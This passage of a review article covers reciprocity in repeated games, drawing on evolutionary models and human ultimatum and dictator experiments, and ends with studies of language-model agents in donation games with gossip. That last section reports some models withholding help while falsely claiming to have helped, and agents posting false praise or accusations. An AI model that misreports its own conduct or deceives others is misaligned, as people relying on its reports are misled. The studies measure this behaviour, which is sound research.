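The critical share assumes that players meet at random. If reciprocators meet each other more often than chance would allow, far fewer of them are needed. Suppose they are rare in the population as a whole, but a fraction r of each reciprocator's partners are reciprocators too. Withholders then earn almost nothing, because they nearly always meet other withholders, and reciprocators do better if

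r ≥ c(1 − δ)/(b − δc)

With the usual values of c = $1 and b = $5, the threshold is 11% at δ = 0.5 and 2.4% at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0 it is c/b, as in the condition r > c/b that Nowak derives for help among relatives, where r is the degree of relatedness.

Players who interact only with their neighbours form such clusters naturally. Ohtsuki and Nowak placed reciprocators and withholders on a network and found that the result depends on how players are replaced. In one version, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with those who earned more having a better chance. In another, successful players reproduce more often and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. For eight neighbours per player, a large population and weak effects of payoffs, their method gives these thresholds for δ:

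| Structure | Reciprocity is an equilibrium | Reciprocators gain at every share |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings | 0.20 | never |
| Neighbours compete for an empty place | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Offspring replace a random neighbour | 0.22 | 0.67 |

If reciprocators spread whatever their share of the population, universal withholding is unstable, so the generous and selfish equilibria no longer coexist. This happens more easily when neighbours compete for an empty place, because the competitors are often not neighbours of each other, so a reciprocator's gifts help its direct rivals less. In the lattice simulations in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, where each site copied its highest-scoring neighbour, withholders spread briefly before tit-for-tat took over most of the lattice.

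A population can also escape universal withholding without clusters. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a route through "suspicious tit-for-tat", which withholds on its first move and then copies its partner. Among withholders it never helps, so it earns the same as they do and can become common by chance. Once it is common, a player who opens with two gifts and then copies its partner can do better than the residents, because its gifts prompt a suspicious player to help. In their game, both players move at the same time, so a single opening gift would leave them taking turns to help. With the second gift, both help in every round from the second onward.

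### How sharing breaks down

Players who always help do exactly as well as reciprocators when nobody makes mistakes and everyone helps, so their numbers can drift upwards. A withholder gets one gift at most from a reciprocator, but a gift on every turn from an unconditional giver. Let y be the share of unconditional givers in a population that otherwise consists of reciprocators. A withholder can invade if

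y > 1 − c/(δb)

This is also the formula for the highest rate at which a generous tit-for-tat player can safely forgive. A withholder gains about as much from many players who each forgive occasionally as from a few who always forgive. With b = $5 and c = $1, unconditional givers must exceed 33% of the population at δ = 0.3, 60% at δ = 0.5 and 78% at δ = 0.9 before withholding earns more than giving. Reciprocity is therefore easier to establish and harder to undermine when players are more patient.

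If players make mistakes, selection favours unconditional givers until withholders appear, so the givers don't need luck to spread. They avoid the long runs of retaliation that follow a slip between two tit-for-tat players. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* describes the whole cycle, from withholders to tit-for-tat to unconditional givers and back to withholders. Generous and selfish conduct thus coexist over time by repeatedly replacing each other.

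The cycle does not depend on these three rules. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, a population can leave any equilibrium in the same way. A rule that does as well as the residents can drift in and give an advantage to another rule that could not have invaded alone. The proof covers games in which individual and collective interests conflict and players make no mistakes.

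García and van Veelen checked this in simulations. They represented strategies as machines with any number of internal states, and mutations could add a state, delete one, or change what the machine did. At δ = 0.75, populations of 512 and 1,024 players moved back and forth between cooperation and withholding. Large populations spent almost all their time in equilibria but eventually left each one. In populations above 500, more than 80% of the moves out of an equilibrium followed the two-step route, and at 1,000 players, 100% did.

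Reputation can block this drift if everyone shares the same opinions. Under the leading eight norms, which Glynatsi and colleagues find stable even with errors, a few players always have a bad reputation. Unconditional givers lower their own payoffs by giving to these players, whereas norm-followers refuse. Such a population must still get past the critical share first.

### Does the better equilibrium win?

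Both players earn more when everybody reciprocates than when nobody does, but evolution or learning need not lead to the better outcome. At δ = 0.25, two reciprocators can expect $2.67 each from a match, while two withholders get nothing. Yet a population that is half reciprocators moves towards withholding, because the critical share is 75%.

In *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, André (2023) discusses two arguments for why evolution would favor the better equilibrium. The first is competition between groups that have settled on different norms. Groups that cooperate do better, so they grow at the expense of the others or have their norms copied. André objects that this requires groups to stay distinct long enough to develop different norms and then compete.

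Migration can certainly undo the process. In Nowak's model of competing groups, members either help unconditionally or never help, and selection favours helping if

b/c > 1 + μ + n/m

where n is the maximum group size, m is the number of groups and μ is the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime. With b/c = 5, four migrants per lifetime are already too many.

Groups of reciprocators are much sturdier, at least when δ is high. At δ = 0.9, two reciprocators in a group with 28 withholders can each expect about 21 cents per match, compared with 17 cents for each withholder. A few migrating reciprocators can therefore turn a selfish group generous, while withholders would have to replace nearly everyone to turn it back. At δ = 0.25 the advantage reverses, and a generous group collapses once more than about a quarter of its members withhold.

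The other argument concerns rare newcomers who meet each other. In an endless game without discounting, a single opening gift doesn't affect a player's average payoff. Newcomers among withholders could therefore use it to recognise one another, cooperate from then on, and earn more than the residents. André considers this advantage very weak, since rare players seldom meet, and almost any other pressure can outweigh it. With discounting, the opening gift lowers the giver's payoff, and newcomers again need to exceed the critical share. Chance meetings between two different kinds of newcomer can also favour selfishness, as when unconditional givers help withholders spread.

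André instead proposes that evolution reaches only equilibria it can build up gradually. The ability to respond to a partner's conduct is a complex trait, and on this view it evolves only if it is beneficial as soon as it appears. This rules out most equilibria in repeated games, including those that rely on arbitrary rules such as cooperating only on odd days. It also means that a population cannot escape universal withholding through suspicious tit-for-tat, because the ability to copy a partner is useless when everyone withholds. By André's definition, a population that starts at an equilibrium stays there, so universal withholding would last unless something other than the repeated game gave players a reason to respond to each other.

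André thus disagrees with García and van Veelen about which new strategies are likely to appear. It is plausible that genetic mutation rarely produces complex but useless abilities. People who learn by imitation, or who bring habits of reciprocity from other parts of their lives, may produce them more readily.

Simulations confirm that such assumptions affect the outcome. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that the usual trio of withholders, tit-for-tat and unconditional givers contains two cooperative rules and only one selfish rule. Adding the other rules that depend on a partner's last move lowered cooperation modestly but noticeably. Most models also assume that every rule is equally likely to mutate into any other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption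 with other plausible patterns and found less cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changing the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced or the length of their memory could change the final outcome from cooperation to defection.

The size of the benefit matters too. The table shows where Zagorsky and colleagues' populations ended up from random starting mixtures, with c = 1. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few runs ended in a mixture led by a version of Forgiver that starts by withholding.

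| Benefit b | Nobody helps | Grim trigger | Mixture containing Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

Random mixtures of 26 rules usually reach the better outcome when help is valuable, but they contain many reciprocators from the start. Prospects are less favourable when a population starts with a single shared strategy and can change only in small steps. LaPorte and colleagues calculated the direction of selection at 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies, with simultaneous moves and a benefit ten times the cost. Selection favoured more help in all four situations at 1,424 of these strategies, and less help in all four at 3,269.

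## How people play when proposing is repeated

In experiments, people share more than the selfish equilibrium predicts even when they meet only once. Their behavior in a single round is therefore the baseline for judging the effect of repetition.

### Offers and refusals in a single round

Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 41.5% of the money on average, and dictators in the dictator game give about 25%. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues calculated these averages from 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results in *Social preferences across different populations* (2021). They counted only experiments in which anonymous players divided at least $4 of real money and chance assigned the roles. About a fifth of the ultimatum results come from games with several rounds, in which players changed partners.

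A recipient can't refuse what a dictator gives, so the difference of 16 percentage points roughly measures how much the responder's veto raises offers. Cochard and colleagues estimate that the gap is about 18 points in countries at the highest level of economic development and 6 points in those at the lowest, though the 6-point gap could be due to chance. Laboratory experiments are more common in rich countries, which may explain part of this variation, because people in laboratories give less as dictators and offer more in the ultimatum game than people elsewhere.

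Schank and Miller (2026), in a simulation study also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, compile figures from older meta-analyses. The average responder would accept 27% of the money, and responders refuse 16% of offers. The most common offer is half. Responders refuse most of the lowest offers and very few equal ones, with the refusal rate falling roughly linearly in between.

A selfish proposer who faces such responders has good reason to be generous. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half. With $10 to divide, the proposer can expect:

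| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |
| $3 | 60% | $4.20 |
| $4 | 80% | $4.80 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 |

Proposers often offer more than the amount that would earn them the most. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) reviews the evidence. Roth and colleagues found in four countries that the most common offer was also the most profitable one. But Lin and Sunder found that 60% of proposers offered more than the most profitable amount, and Henrich and colleagues found that the most common offer exceeded that amount in most of 15 small-scale societies.

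### One opponent or many

In *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, Slembeck (1999) had people play the ultimatum game repeatedly against the same opponent. On average, they behaved more competitively and failed more often to reach agreement than people who get a new opponent each round. Slembeck found a significant number of "tough" players as well as the fair ones known from earlier experiments.

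Conflict can increase even when partners are patient. Equal division can then be an equilibrium, but so can many other divisions, and the theory does not explain how two people settle on one. Suppose a proposer offers $3 out of $10, and each player expects the other to give in soon. A responder who refuses loses $3 now but gains $2 in every later round if the proposer moves to $5. A proposer who stays at $3 forgoes the $5 it could have kept by offering half, but gains $2 in every later round if the responder gives in. With 20 rounds left, either player can earn more overall by holding out for a few rounds if the other then gives in, but neither earns anything until one of them does.

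In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) studied who yields first when opponents change. They recruited 128 students in Jena who had all taken part in an ultimatum experiment before, and divided them into groups of four proposers and four responders. Everyone kept the same role for 100 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly paired the proposers and responders in each group, so each player met each of the four possible opponents about 25 times. The proposer offered a whole number of points out of 10 while the responder set the lowest offer they would accept. Both then saw the two numbers. Half the participants also saw the median offer and median demand in the other three pairs.

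Offers averaged 4.97 points and demands averaged 4.79. At first, about 60% of choices were equal splits, and this share rose over about the first 50 rounds. The information about other pairs did not significantly change average offers or demands. Based on their average payment, participants earned about 97% of the money available, so they lost very little to refusals.

The proposers had to yield, and they had more to lose from a failed deal. If a proposer offers 4 points and the responder demands 5, the proposer misses out on 5 points and the responder on 4. Avrahami and colleagues measured players' regret over such losses, as well as proposers' regret at having offered more than necessary, and compared it with what players did next. The average correlation was about 0.52 for proposers and 0.28 for responders, excluding 48 players who chose 5 points in all 100 rounds and so did not visibly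 learn anything.

Equal splits became much less common in the last few rounds, mainly because responders lowered their demands. Few proposers took advantage of this. If responders had refused low offers only because they disliked unfairness, they would have had no reason to demand less at the end. Many therefore seem to have refused partly to get better offers later, even though the next offer would probably come from someone else. With only four proposers in a group, the responder would meet the same proposer again, and a refusal could lead that proposer to offer more.

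*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven studies of repeated play with changing partners. With experience, responders accepted high offers more often and low offers less often, so they do not seem to learn to accept every offer. A responder was also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer had been larger. Cooper and Dutcher compared several models and found that a preference for reciprocity explained these patterns best, ahead of trial-and-error learning and a fixed dislike of unequal outcomes.

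### Taking turns and swapping roles

In theory, win-stay, lose-shift does well when partners move at the same time, and generous tit-for-tat does well when they take turns. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested this with people in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). Participants mostly cooperated in both versions. About 70% played a strategy resembling win-stay, lose-shift, and about 30% played one resembling generous tit-for-tat.

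As the theory predicted, the first type tended to do better with simultaneous moves and the second with alternating ones. But people kept to the same type of strategy regardless of the order of moves. Those who resembled win-stay, lose-shift lost less to defectors than strict followers of the rule would have, and were quicker to exploit partners who always cooperated.

Few experiments have ultimatum proposers swap roles with their partners. In one of the two experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, participants played the ultimatum game once, then reversed roles and played it again. Offers were mostly half of the money or less, and responders accepted larger offers more often, as in ordinary single-round games. But one swap is a weak test of the theory because the second proposer has no later round to consider.

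The closest test for dictators is Charness and Genicot's insurance experiment, in which chance picked the giver in each round. People gave more when another round was more likely. Repetition by itself may reduce giving. In Cochard and colleagues' data, gifts were about 16 percentage points lower in repeated dictator games than in single ones, while offers in repeated ultimatum games were only about 3 points lower. Only four of the dictator studies used repetition, so the 16-point estimate is uncertain.

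### A name for giving and a name for refusing

Wedekind and Milinski also tested whether people help strangers who have helped others. In *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* (2000), students in groups took turns as donors and recipients, and a gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost the donor. Donors could see what the recipient had done as a donor in earlier rounds. They knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so a recipient could not repay them directly. Recipients who had been more generous to others received help more often.

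This is good evidence that people take a stranger's record into account, but weaker evidence that they do so for their own benefit. A donor who turned down a stingy recipient saved money but added a refusal to their own record, which is the flaw in image scoring. Donors may have accepted this mark on their record because they liked rewarding generous people, or because they expected others to understand why they had refused.

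Responders can also build a reputation. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes a test in which responders played a series of ultimatum games, each with a different proposer. In one condition, proposers could see what the responder had done in earlier games, and in the other they could not. Most responders demanded more when proposers could see their record, as the reputation model of the ultimatum game predicts. But they also refused low offers when proposers could not see it, which that model cannot explain.

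Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, found a weaker effect of reputation. They used a "mini" ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between two divisions. One always gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2. The other might be an equal split, or $10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder. The same $2 can seem mean or kind depending on what else the proposer could have offered. In earlier experiments of this kind, responders refused it most often when the alternative was an equal split. They refused it much less often when the alternative was nothing, 9% of the time in one experiment by Falk and colleagues and almost 28% in one by Sutter.

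Güney and Newell let responders build a reputation and meet the same proposers again. This affected refusals only when the offer no longer revealed the proposer's intentions.

The two results can be reconciled. Suppose a responder would refuse anything under $3 in private and anything under $4 in public. Fehr and Fischbacher's design can detect that change, but in the mini game the responder refuses $2 in both cases, so reputation seems to make no difference.

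### Does a generous equilibrium attract people?

People may not play a generous equilibrium even when one exists. The best evidence on how they play comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas with simultaneous moves, so it applies only indirectly to games with alternating roles.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games that had a known last round. Some of the random games had the same expected length as the fixed ones. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, so they were responding to the prospect of future rounds and not simply to the length of the game.

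Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave 266 participants time to learn by having them play many repeated games, each with a new partner. In every round, a player earned 25 points if both defected, 50 for defecting against a cooperator and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round was 0.5 or 0.75.

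The table shows whether cooperation is an equilibrium in each of the six treatments, and the critical share of grim-trigger players for these payoffs.

| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Equilibrium? | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No | none is enough |
| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | 72% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | 38% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | 81% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | 27% |
| 0.75 | 48 | Yes | 16% |

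Cooperation declined with experience to a low level where it was not an equilibrium, but it did not reliably increase where it was one. It was in the majority only in the last two treatments, which have the lowest critical shares. It did not reach a majority in the treatment with a critical share of 38%, although it is risk-dominant there. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that even risk dominance, the stricter standard, does not guarantee cooperation.

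*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and pools their results. Cooperation was more common where it could be an equilibrium, but rates were high only where cooperating was a good choice even for a player who was quite unsure what the partner would do.

If the same holds for partners who take turns, the equilibrium threshold for δ is a poor guide to what people will do. With b = $5 and c = $1, helping is an equilibrium at δ = 0.3 but requires many reciprocators, so most people would probably learn to withhold. At δ = 0.9, helping requires very few reciprocators, so most people would probably learn to help.

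### Facing a generous or an extortionate partner

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski ran an experiment in which people played against computer programs that used generous or extortionate strategies. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. The 60 participants, first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, each played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves against one of four programs. They knew they would face the same opponent for many rounds, but not that it was a program.

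In each round a player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. The strongly extortionate program made sure that its earnings above 10 cents were three times the participant's. The strongly generous program accepted a shortfall below 30 cents three times as large as the participant's. Using the programs' published rules, one can work out what a participant would earn per round in the long run:

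| Program | Participant always cooperates: participant / program | Participant always defects: participant / program |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19 / 37 cents | 10 / 10 cents |
| Strongly generous | 30 / 30 cents | 22 / 7 cents |

Always cooperating earns the most money against both programs. Compared with always defecting, it earns 9 cents more per round against the extortionate program and 8 cents more against the generous one. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have learned to cooperate with either.

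Participants cooperated 31% of the time with each program in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation rose to 85% with the strongly generous program but was only 33% with the strongly extortionate one. Over the whole game, the averages were 70% and 30%. For the milder versions of the two programs, the averages were 65% and 40%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

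McAvoy and colleagues take this as evidence that people care about fairness, since a participant who cooperates with the extortionate program earns about half as much as the program. They also cite an experiment in which participants knew they were playing against a computer and the difference disappeared.

Both findings also fit a more calculating motive. People who believe their opponent is human may refuse to cooperate in the hope of getting better terms, much as a responder rejects a low offer. Refusing cannot win better terms from a program that cannot change its rule. Telling people that they face a computer therefore removes this motive along with any concern about a fair result.

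The extortionate program was also harder to learn from. It never cooperated first after both sides had defected, so participants had to give up 10 cents to find out whether it would respond. It then cooperated in the next round only 54% of the time. The generous program cooperated first in that situation about a third of the time. McAvoy and colleagues' simulated selfish learners coped equally well with both programs, but they could compare the exact long-run payoffs of two strategies, which a person cannot do after a few dozen rounds.

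Caring about fairness may even benefit a player in the long run. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of learners who gradually adjusted their strategies in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. When both learners cared only about their own payoffs, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating. Most pairs cooperated if one learner instead tried to raise the joint payoff when the two earned similar amounts and to narrow the gap when they didn't. A selfish partner always earned at least as much as this fairness-minded learner. Even so, the fairness-minded rule spread through the simulated population once learners had about 60 chances to revise their strategies, because selfish learners earned so little with each other.

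### Fairness, habit or calculation

A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 may dislike unequal outcomes, want to hurt the proposer, or hope for better offers later. The third motive should be absent in a single anonymous game. Güney and Newell describe the objection that people may still act as they would in everyday life, where they usually meet again and others hear what they did. In support of this, Haley and Fessler found that people gave away more money when the computer screen displayed a pair of eyes. But Fehr and Fischbacher's responders demanded more when their record was public, so they could tell the two situations apart, though they may still have carried some everyday habits into the private games.

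Comparing the same person's behaviour in two games can narrow down their possible motives. Capraro, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found people who refused low ultimatum offers but gave nothing as dictators. If they had wanted equal outcomes, they would have shared as dictators too, so spite is a more likely explanation for their refusals.

Capraro's own experiment tested a third possibility, that people want to do what they consider right. In a preliminary survey, 92% of people said half was the morally right offer, and 72% said half was the right minimum to demand. Participants in the main experiment played the ultimatum game and chose between an equal division and a more efficient one, one of which was labelled "nice". People who followed the label wherever it appeared would be acting on moral preferences. Capraro found no sign that such preferences affected play in the ultimatum game. A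 dislike of inequality explained the demands, and the same dislike combined with some self-interest explained the offers.

These comparisons concern single rounds. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) compared how much people gave as dictators with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with occasional errors in players' moves. More generous dictators cooperated more, but only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly because it earns them more in the long run. That conclusion concerns partners who can reward each other, so it does not explain why responders turn down money from strangers they will never meet again.

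## Language-model agents as donors and recipients

A language model writes text in reply to instructions, called the prompt. Experimenters can state the player's goal in the prompt, whereas they have to infer why a human player shares. Zhu and colleagues told their models to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to maximise only their own discounted payoff. Models that follow this instruction should help only when helping increases that payoff.

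### Nine agents and a public log

In each run, nine agents, all copies of one model, play the donation game with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99. Each agent alternates between donor and recipient. Every pair meets once, so a run has 36 meetings and each agent is the donor four times.

Only the two partners see what the donor does. In the runs with gossip, the recipient then posts a comment on a public log, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read the log before they decide. Recipients can lie, and no formula turns their comments into scores.

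Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than today's best. They class four as chat models, which answer directly, and four as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The first two columns use δ = 0.99, and only the "known end" column comes from games with a stated last round.

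| Model | No gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 36% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 0% | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat (chat) | 0% | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
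| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |

Selfish donors should never help in the first three conditions. In the last two, δ is above c/b = 0.2, so helping and withholding are both equilibria. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini fit this pattern closely, and in the last two conditions they mostly help, which is the better equilibrium. GPT-4o Mini helps almost every time whenever there is gossip, even at δ = 0.1, where a gift of 5 in the next round is worth only 0.5 now.

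When the game had a known end and no gossip, seven of the eight models never helped. The paper reports that GPT-4o Mini helped 23% of the time, but this looks like a copying error. The model's whole row also appears in the results for a different game, and the average payoff in it is about twice what a 23% helping rate could produce.

The games described as open-ended also stopped after 36 meetings. Only the description differed between these games and those with a known end, so the comparison is clean, but it doesn't show whether help would last for hundreds of rounds. The open-ended description was also impossible to fulfil, because nine agents who never meet twice run out of partners after 36 meetings. An agent that noticed this could have reasoned backward from the last round.

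The prompts in the main experiments also explained how to find an equilibrium, by working backwards if the game had a known end and by the single-deviation test if it did not. Without this explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped every time in the open-ended game with gossip. But Zhu and colleagues report no results without it for games with a known end, so the advice to work backwards may explain part of the collapse in those games.

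Gossip also helped in an investment game, where one agent sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second agent decides how much to return, as in a dictator game. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents invested nothing without gossip. With gossip, they invested 70% of what they had and returned 47% of what they received, more than the third that an investor needs to break even. Kimi-K2-Instruct agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

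### What the comments need to convey

In a further test, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0 about the donor. In some runs, all agents were told that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, and in others the signals had no stated meaning. Another test kept the free comments but let donors post their own account of what they had done. The table shows how often donors helped at δ = 0.99.

| Model | Free comments | 1 or 0, meaning given | 1 or 0, no meaning given | Comments plus donor's account |
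|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |

When the signals had no stated meaning, o4-mini dropped from 98% to 20%. In one meeting, an o4-mini donor reasoned that nobody would know how to read the signals, so helping could not benefit it. It refused to help, and the recipient then posted a 0, as the convention would have required. Although each agent could have guessed the code, the donor could not count on the others to do so.

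Once the signals had a stated meaning, four models did as well as they had with free comments. The other four did worse, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that full sentences carry useful context about norms. The evidence for this is weak, because some of the averages have standard errors of 20 points or more. For the strongest models, words seem to help mainly because praise and criticism already have a shared meaning.

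Letting donors describe their own conduct did more damage. Qwen3-235B-Instruct donors stopped helping, and 64% of the time they falsely claimed to have helped. One donor argued that nobody had a track record in the first round, so readers would not know whether to believe the donor or the recipient. LLaMA 4 Maverick donors almost always withheld help and claimed to have given it. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner donors always helped and told the truth.

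Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that never helped and never commented. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two colluders always withheld help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could check the log against their own experience and disregard accusers who had refused to help them.

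### A gap in the gossip theorem

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that truthful gossip can sustain help whenever δ is at least c/b. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients report what the donor did. Donors help everyone except players who have been reported for refusing, and a single report excludes a player permanently.

The proof works as long as everybody helps. But suppose B, who has a clean record, is the donor for A, who has been reported for refusing to help. Under the rule, B must withhold help. A then truthfully reports that B withheld, and B also loses all future help. At δ = 0.99, helping A and keeping a clean record is worth about 198 units to B, while obeying the rule is worth nothing. B therefore helps A, so the threat meant to deter A is not credible, a flaw that image scoring shares.

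A second problem is that the rule still requires a player with a bad record to help players with clean ones, even though helping cannot clear its own record. Such a player does better by keeping its money. The proposed strategies therefore fail the single-deviation test after some histories, so they are not a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Simple standing fixes both problems because it excuses B's refusal and lets A regain good standing by helping. The public log contains enough information to apply it, since readers can look up A's standing when A reports B. The threshold for δ is again c/b.

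A grim trigger for the whole community would not fix the proof. If one reported refusal made everyone stop helping, the recipient who had been refused would lose its own future help by reporting it. At δ = 0.99, hiding the refusal would save this recipient about 197 units. Recipients would therefore report help they never received, and donors could refuse to help without being punished.

Even under simple standing, a recipient earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth, because it never meets the donor again and its own reputation depends only on what it does as a donor. A small charge for commenting, or a small bribe from the donor, would be enough to end honest reporting. Commenting was free in the experiments, but some agents still posted false reports. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recipient praised a donor who had given nothing, and a Qwen3-235B-Instruct recipient condemned one who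 had helped.

The runs in which everyone helped cannot show how agents would treat a justified refusal, because nobody in them ever had a bad record.

### Earlier groups of agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether generosity would grow over generations. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor for 12 rounds. Donors could give any share of what they had, and the recipient received double that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

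Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those on GPT-4o became less generous, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. In one sample of strategies, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62% for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

Three of the five Claude groups succeeded. Their first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two groups that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity. Such a threshold would resemble the critical share of reciprocators in evolutionary models, but five runs are too few to establish that one exists.

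The rise in generosity among Claude agents may not have come from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have changed even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses a neutral condition to separate the effect of selection from the effect of such differences between new agents and survivors, though in another game.

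In another version, donors could also spend some of their own money to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than in the version without it, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not reason back from the end. Zhu and colleagues describe the experiment as a finite game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium, but that description fits a game with a known last round. The agents still had a reason to withhold help that they would not have in the standard donation game, because they had to be richer than half of the group to survive, and every gift made a rival richer.

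*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies 20 GPT-4o Mini agents that chose their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some agents had instructions to favour the group and others to favour themselves. After each meeting, each agent wrote an opinion of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. Agents could also gossip. By the end, they cooperated 93% of the time, or 90% if they could form opinions but not gossip. Without either, cooperation fell to 9%.

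Gossip made so little difference here because agents could remember bad partners and avoid them. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model went from 36% without gossip to 99% with it when the agents were strangers who never met again.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by 60% and the members shared it equally. If all seven were in one group, a contributor got back 23% of each token it put in. In one of the groups, members could also pay to reward or fine each other.

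Agents running on o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of their choices. Those running on Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, never gave so little and averaged 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with the same design. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can lead models to pursue their own payoff to the group's detriment. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, so they help only when a good reputation is rewarded.

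The public goods game does not distinguish between these two explanations, because its agents got new identities each round. None could build a reputation, so a purely selfish player would have contributed nothing whether or not it was sensitive to reputation. The donation game with gossip is a better test, and there DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini helped almost every time.

The prompts also differed. Zhu and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payoff, so their results show how well a model pursues a selfish goal it has been given. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents no goal, but o1-mini agents still often justified their choices by their own payoff. A model could adopt a selfish goal without being told to and still be generous whenever that serves the goal. However, o1-mini agents did not serve that goal especially well, averaging 39.8 tokens per round compared with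 46.8 for Llama-3.3-70B agents.

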